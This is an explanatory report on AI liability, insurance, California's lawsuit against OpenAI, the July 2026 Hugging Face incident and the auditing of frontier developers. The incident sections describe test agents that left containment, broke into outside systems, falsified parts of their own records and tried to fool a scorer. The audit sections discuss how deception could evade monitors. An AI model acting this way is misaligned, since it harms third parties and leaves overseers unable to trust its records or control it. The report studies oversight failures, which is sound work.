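No court could make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupted it or destroyed the legal system. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes collecting some of the money beforehand, through punitive damages in cases where an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have done far worse. He would also treat some advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability, and require companies to carry insurance.

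Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same fault is also likely to cause four smaller accidents, a court could add $25 million to the damages in each. On average, the company would pay for the risk of the disaster even if it never happened. Weil proposes adding the most in cases where preventing the small accident would also do the most to prevent the large one, rather than dividing the amount equally.

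The courts would need to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the company should pay only $250,000 per accident. Weil can answer that leaving the damages out amounts to estimating the chance at zero, which is probably a worse estimate.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. If one of the four accidents cost its victim $2 million, the extra $25 million would be 12.5 times that amount. The Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, but in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so legislators would probably have to change several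 laws for the scheme to work.

Large penalties for near misses also give companies a reason to hide them or settle quietly, so the scheme would need a strong duty to report incidents. It also depends on near misses happening, and a model that concealed a harmful objective until it could do great damage might cause no smaller accidents first.

### How insurers treat AI

Insurers normally price policies using past claims, but frontier AI has a short claims record and changes quickly. Many older business policies neither include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" coverage. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

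Insurers began to close this gap in late 2025, when several asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI. One of them, AIG, said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policies introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (National Law Review, *The AI Exclusion Wave*). The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from general business policies. Another insurer, Berkley, has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion. It covers any "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity", though courts may find such broad definitions ambiguous and interpret them against the insurer (National Law Review, *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*).

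Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction, and some now expressly cover security failures caused by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a software company's databases using valid credentials, so such a policy might not have covered the loss.

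Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million on average, and almost always between $70 million and $130 million. If every customer uses the same AI model and one fault would trigger all the claims, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. An Aon executive has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error (Infosecurity Magazine).

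Specialist cover for AI is still small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, 0.5% of the cost of the accident in the earlier example. The head of one specialist AI insurer told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some industry officials want the government to step in, as it did for nuclear power.

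Before selling these policies, insurers often run simulated tasks to estimate how frequently a model makes mistakes. The tests amount to an informal audit, and an insurer can lose money if its estimate is wrong. But an insurer that caps its payment at $50 million has little reason to investigate the risk of a disaster that would cost billions. Insurers also have no better way than other inspectors to detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

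### California's case against OpenAI

Governments can also sue before victims have proved individual losses. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents that included its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reports that this is the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. OpenAI already faced suits from eight other states over harm to ChatGPT users, and more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in British Columbia.

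The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. The state can try to prove this from the company's statements and records, without explaining why the agents did what they did.

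The state also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference that affects a community or many people. It argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A court that agrees can order a company to remove the danger before it causes a larger accident.

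Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from older homes. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

Foreseeability is likely to be important. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models did not behave predictably and tested them without adequate containment. On this argument, a developer that cannot predict exactly what a model will do has more reason to contain it and is not excused for failing to. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told investigators and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

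OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

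California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately, as California courts did in a surgical mesh case that cost Johnson & Johnson about $302 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order that changes how it tests models could matter more than either sum.

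The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a developer. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that more than 80 incidents is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Private victims usually have less power to demand records than a state does, and many would not know there was anything to ask for.

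## Investigations of the 2026 AI agent incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four of its private code repositories. OpenAI later showed outside investigators about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, far more than the few dozen redacted messages that California says it got by subpoena. The case is therefore a good test of how much people can learn about an AI system after something goes wrong.

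The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a shared internal service, and roughly 1,200 of them used it to leave one another notes. About 700 joined the attack.

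### Who noticed, and when

The technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use message boards in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, and staff traced this to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
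| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It locked the agents out, and told the public on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs |
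| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the incident to an autonomous system of AI agents, which the company had detected and analysed largely with its own AI tools. The company did not yet know which model the agents ran on, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

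Hugging Face had no access to the research model, yet it shut the agents out about two days after they first got in. OpenAI had the model and all its records, but did not connect the agents to the attack until 12 days after they first reached the internet. Even the alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face also had some luck, because many of the agents, including the attack's main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July. The outside investigators could not find out why.

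### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

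OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but it agreed beforehand that they could describe the terms of the inquiry. They could also state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text making this clear, and they reported that it had not. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let the investigators publish 30 of these, so they paraphrased others.

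The inquiry covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It left out how training had produced that behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators therefore could not confirm OpenAI's account of these matters. They did not see that account before both reports came out on the same day.

The investigators got most of the evidence late. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, and the investigators tested how complete it was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for their senders in the set. They found 99, which is enough to be 95% confident that the set included the senders of at least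 95% of the messages.

In the larger set, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. They found this in at least 96 records, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious test of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They would probably have missed the falsification if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days.

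OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of these attempts that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. OpenAI should say whether they do, because inspectors need to know which records an agent can alter.

Many records ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A model from another company would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have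 had to share confidential records with a competitor.

The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. That ruled out some useful experiments, such as giving the same agents solvable tasks to see whether they still attacked anyone.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them instead wanted information from Hugging Face about how ExploitGym would score their work.

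Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and inferred that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

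The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. An AI model labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlap.

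Hugging Face's staff could see only what the agents did on its systems. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do, which is consistent with either motive.

The difference matters for prevention. A company can keep answers out of reach of agents that look for them. But agents that want to fool a scorer also have a reason to tamper with their records, the main evidence an inspector would use.

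The agents' written reasoning was often incriminating. Agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. The investigators searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none, and they found very little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks. This is some evidence that the agents had no such plans, but the result would have been the same if agents had left those plans out of their written reasoning.

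Some of the most useful evidence does not depend on knowing the agents' motives. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more time to work. A company could act on both findings by removing impossible tasks and setting shorter time limits.

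### Poor oversight or poor understanding?

On one reading, competent institutions would have prevented the attack without any interpretability research. OpenAI's staff had evidence of forbidden behaviour on three occasions before the attack. A rule that agents must stop whenever they get around a restriction would have ended the run on 27 June at the latest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

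OpenAI partly agrees. It was already using AI to monitor its models' written reasoning, but mainly when its own staff used them for coding. It estimates that its current, wider monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is less reassuring because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack and gave no rate of false alarms. Staff also let the run continue after receiving an alert on 27 June, so they needed a clearer rule for responding to alerts as well as more of them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

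The other reading is that OpenAI did not understand its own model. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, but discovered only after the attack that training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it and was rewarded. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If staff had known this in June, they would probably have taken the message board more seriously.

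Both readings are partly right, but the second gives little support to the demand for full understanding. OpenAI lacked knowledge of how its model tended to behave, and it later got much of that knowledge from training records it already had, without needing to explain the model's internal workings. Interpretability might have revealed the problem sooner, but neither investigation tested that. The case also provides little evidence about models that conceal their plans, because these agents discussed theirs openly in their reasoning and on the board.

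### Three other cases

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The misconfiguration was a failure of containment, and the delay of up to three months in finding and disclosing the breaches suggests weak monitoring as well. Explaining why the models went ahead against real organisations requires understanding the models, which better network settings would not provide.

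Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had also been responsible for breaches. But outsiders would need records like those from the Hugging Face case to judge whether poor containment or unexpected aims did more to cause them.

In June, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September. That delay was a failure of reporting, whatever the agent was trying to do. A duty to notify the owner of an affected system within a few days would address it, if the developer had noticed the access.

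### How an air accident inquiry differs

Air accident investigators also have to reconstruct events from records and depend on the manufacturer for technical help. But American law gives the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) powers that METR and Redwood lacked.

| | NTSB inquiry | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Airlines must report accidents immediately | OpenAI invited the investigators |
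| Evidence | Airlines must preserve wreckage and recordings, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas | OpenAI chose what to supply, and the investigators could ask for more |
| Scope | The NTSB decides, and often examines the company and its regulator | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Testing | Investigators can test the parts involved | Investigators could not run the main model |
| Publication | The NTSB publishes its findings and much of its evidence | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

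Investigators who need a company's invitation may also consider whether they will be invited again. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting it. They stand by their conclusions. They refused a fee, so they avoided the most obvious pressure on the auditors in Gujarat, but they still depended on the company's goodwill.

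Investigators with legal powers can still lack good evidence. When a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2024, the NTSB found that Boeing had no record of the work in which its staff had removed the plug. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of audio, and had recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased small parts of many records. Developers could reduce such losses by storing complete logs where agents can't reach them.

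Air accident inquiries are also slow. The NTSB took about 17 months to finish its door plug investigation, although it publishes preliminary findings within weeks. Wijk and colleagues published their report five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents' role, and that speed is useful when companies replace their models every few months.

METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers could run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would fill two of the largest gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry, but a company could still refuse unless a law or contract required it to cooperate.

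### How often do agents misbehave?

According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 cases in which large companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people used such agents, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The count also excludes cases that nobody noticed or disclosed. It could rise because agents are getting worse or because companies are looking harder.

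Even the Hugging Face attack doesn't give a useful estimate of how often agents attack. The ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers could have been 3.5% of them (if there were 20,000) or 1% (if there were 70,000). Neither figure would predict how often an agent working alone attacks someone, because these agents encouraged one another to join the attack.

The conditions were also unusual. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. But it gave only the ratio, not the rates themselves. If the original rate were 1 in 100, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 10,000, or 100 incidents for every million tasks of this type. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because airlines record their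 flight hours as well as their accidents. AI developers would have to publish the number of agent runs to make a similar calculation possible.

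## How frontier AI developers are inspected now

No law obliged OpenAI to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. As of December 2026, most inspection of frontier developers still happens by invitation, on terms each company negotiates with each inspector. Illinois and the European Union have gone further, and California may follow.

### How much an audit takes on trust

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on what auditors can see, how long they stay, and how hard it would be for the company to deceive them.

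| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
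| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks had never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

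Suppose a company claims that it has never trained a model more capable than the one it sells. An AAL-1 auditor would accept a written statement. An AAL-2 auditor would check samples of the logs and computing records, but could miss a secret training run. At AAL-3, auditors would account for all of the company's computing, so a large secret run would leave a gap in the figures. At AAL-4, they would also test the chips for tampering, in case the company had falsified the figures. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

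Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice at the time, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. Most other outside evaluators had only black-box access and tested a model only once. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

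The levels mainly measure how well an audit resists deception by the company. A model with a hidden objective could fool both an honest company and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues include interpretability research at AAL-3, but they still list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at that level.

### Why they audit companies

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can fall into abstraction error, judging a whole company by one part of it:

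- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company or at a large customer.
- The company changes the filters, instructions or tools after the audit.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as an agent, in a series of harmless-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the weights from a poorly protected internal system and run them without any filters.

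The Hugging Face attack fits the first description, because an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a company can't say what a tenth of its chips were used for last month, it may be hiding a training run or may not know what its own staff are doing, and either would be useful for an auditor to know. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might review the company's safety culture once a year, each new release as it happens, and the public product's behaviour continuously.

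### Who inspects, and on whose money

METR is the most prominent evaluator. It is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It does not take payment from AI companies or their employees. But it can work with unreleased models and use some products without paying for all the computing, and it has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

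Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, do similar work on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, so it does not need contracts from developers, but it still depends on them for voluntary access. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

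Inspection is harder because companies do not want inspectors to copy their models, and inspectors do not want companies to see the tests and train their models to pass them. The institute and Anthropic have tried running evaluations inside a sealed area of a chip that protects both the model and the tests, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

Evaluators often have little time as well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment, but it got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such tests, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A staff member at another evaluator, Palisade Research, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common.

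### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing within days that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic pays for this work directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one Enron's auditor had.

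The arrangement with METR avoids that problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, however, that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

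Redactions can prevent readers from checking an inspector's conclusions. In the autumn, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI research done by AI probably caused most of the increase. But METR wrote that the published version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on whether the acceleration will continue.

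OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI must approve the employees it interviews |
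| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

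These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

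Some of the terms do protect Apollo's independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

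Apollo's four months and its access to training data are closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But AAL-2 also requires interviews across the company and a check on whether the company follows its own policies. Mowshowitz observes that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of making that check. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, depending on how many documents and employees its team can reach in practice.

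### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

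An employee who sends an evaluator an internal document may break a confidentiality policy and also help the evaluator find a fault, so both sides could be partly right. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether dismissal was justified.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk to inspectors. Inspectors would then lose useful help, because employees often know which records to ask for. All three researchers later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a stake in the dispute, but they also saw the negotiations. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access.

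### What the law requires

Illinois appears to have the strictest AI audit law in the United States. In July 2026, its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law seems to require developers to use these organisations or auditors, because the state presents mandatory oversight as a new proposal in the recommendations it published on 18 November.

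The California Government Operations Agency wrote those recommendations with advice from four outside experts. A dash in the table marks a point the published summaries leave open.

| Rule and status | Who inspects | Who chooses and pays | Access | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Independent verification organisations and registered auditors | The company hires them | — | None |
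| California recommendations (not binding) | Licensed verification organisations | The state might assign them, and companies would pay fees | Enough to assess models at every stage, with unredacted findings for the state | Emergency shutdown orders |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | Independent auditors, every year | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act (powers in force since 2 August 2026) | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The Commission, with public money | The model and, if necessary, its source code | It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
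| FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) | Verification organisations with a government licence | — | — | — |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor or evaluator | The company | Not specified | None |

The EU has the strongest powers now in force. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents do not show whether it complies, or if the model may pose a large-scale risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act only recommends that developers hire outside evaluators, as NPR notes, so the EU still relies heavily on companies for routine testing.

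California's proposals would go further than its current law by requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down and to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters). A shorter deadline helps only once a company has noticed an incident. The proposals would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this power as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

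An emergency shutdown would work roughly as follows, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*:

1. Officials find compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model.
2. They order the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger. The order takes effect immediately.
3. The developer can challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it.
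4. Officials lift the order once the immediate danger has passed.
5. The state's emergency office investigates and updates its safety guidance.

The state can use this power without explaining the model's internal workings, but it must recognise the danger in time. A shutdown order can't recall weights that somebody has already copied. Legislators must approve all of this before it can take effect. They could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over in January, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

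Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the plan for independent verification organisations. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The same applies to the American AI Security Act.

For now, the nearest thing to a national rule is the one-page White House accord of 29 September. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

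### Can inspectors stay independent?

Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful if they want a company to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool.

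Paying evaluators from a common pool would remove the pressure to please the company being evaluated, but METR takes no fees from companies and its staff still feel pressure because they need access, which a company can refuse next time. Having the state assign evaluations, as California has suggested, would address both problems if the law also guaranteed access. Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to this idea, since random assignment was part of a package of reforms that made auditors there more honest. The state could also revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms.

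Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan answers that strong requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Experience with New York's hiring law suggests that both are right. Few audits were published because the law was vague about when it applied and there was little enforcement.

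### Too few people and too narrow a focus

METR now has six employees working at Anthropic. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, most of METR's staff. Kevin Werbach, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

Money could help the field grow. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, expanded from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, because no single group has all the skills. They also doubt that governments could do most of the work, because public agencies struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. A law that required audits next year would probably create demand faster than anyone could train good auditors,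 and companies could hire weak ones instead.

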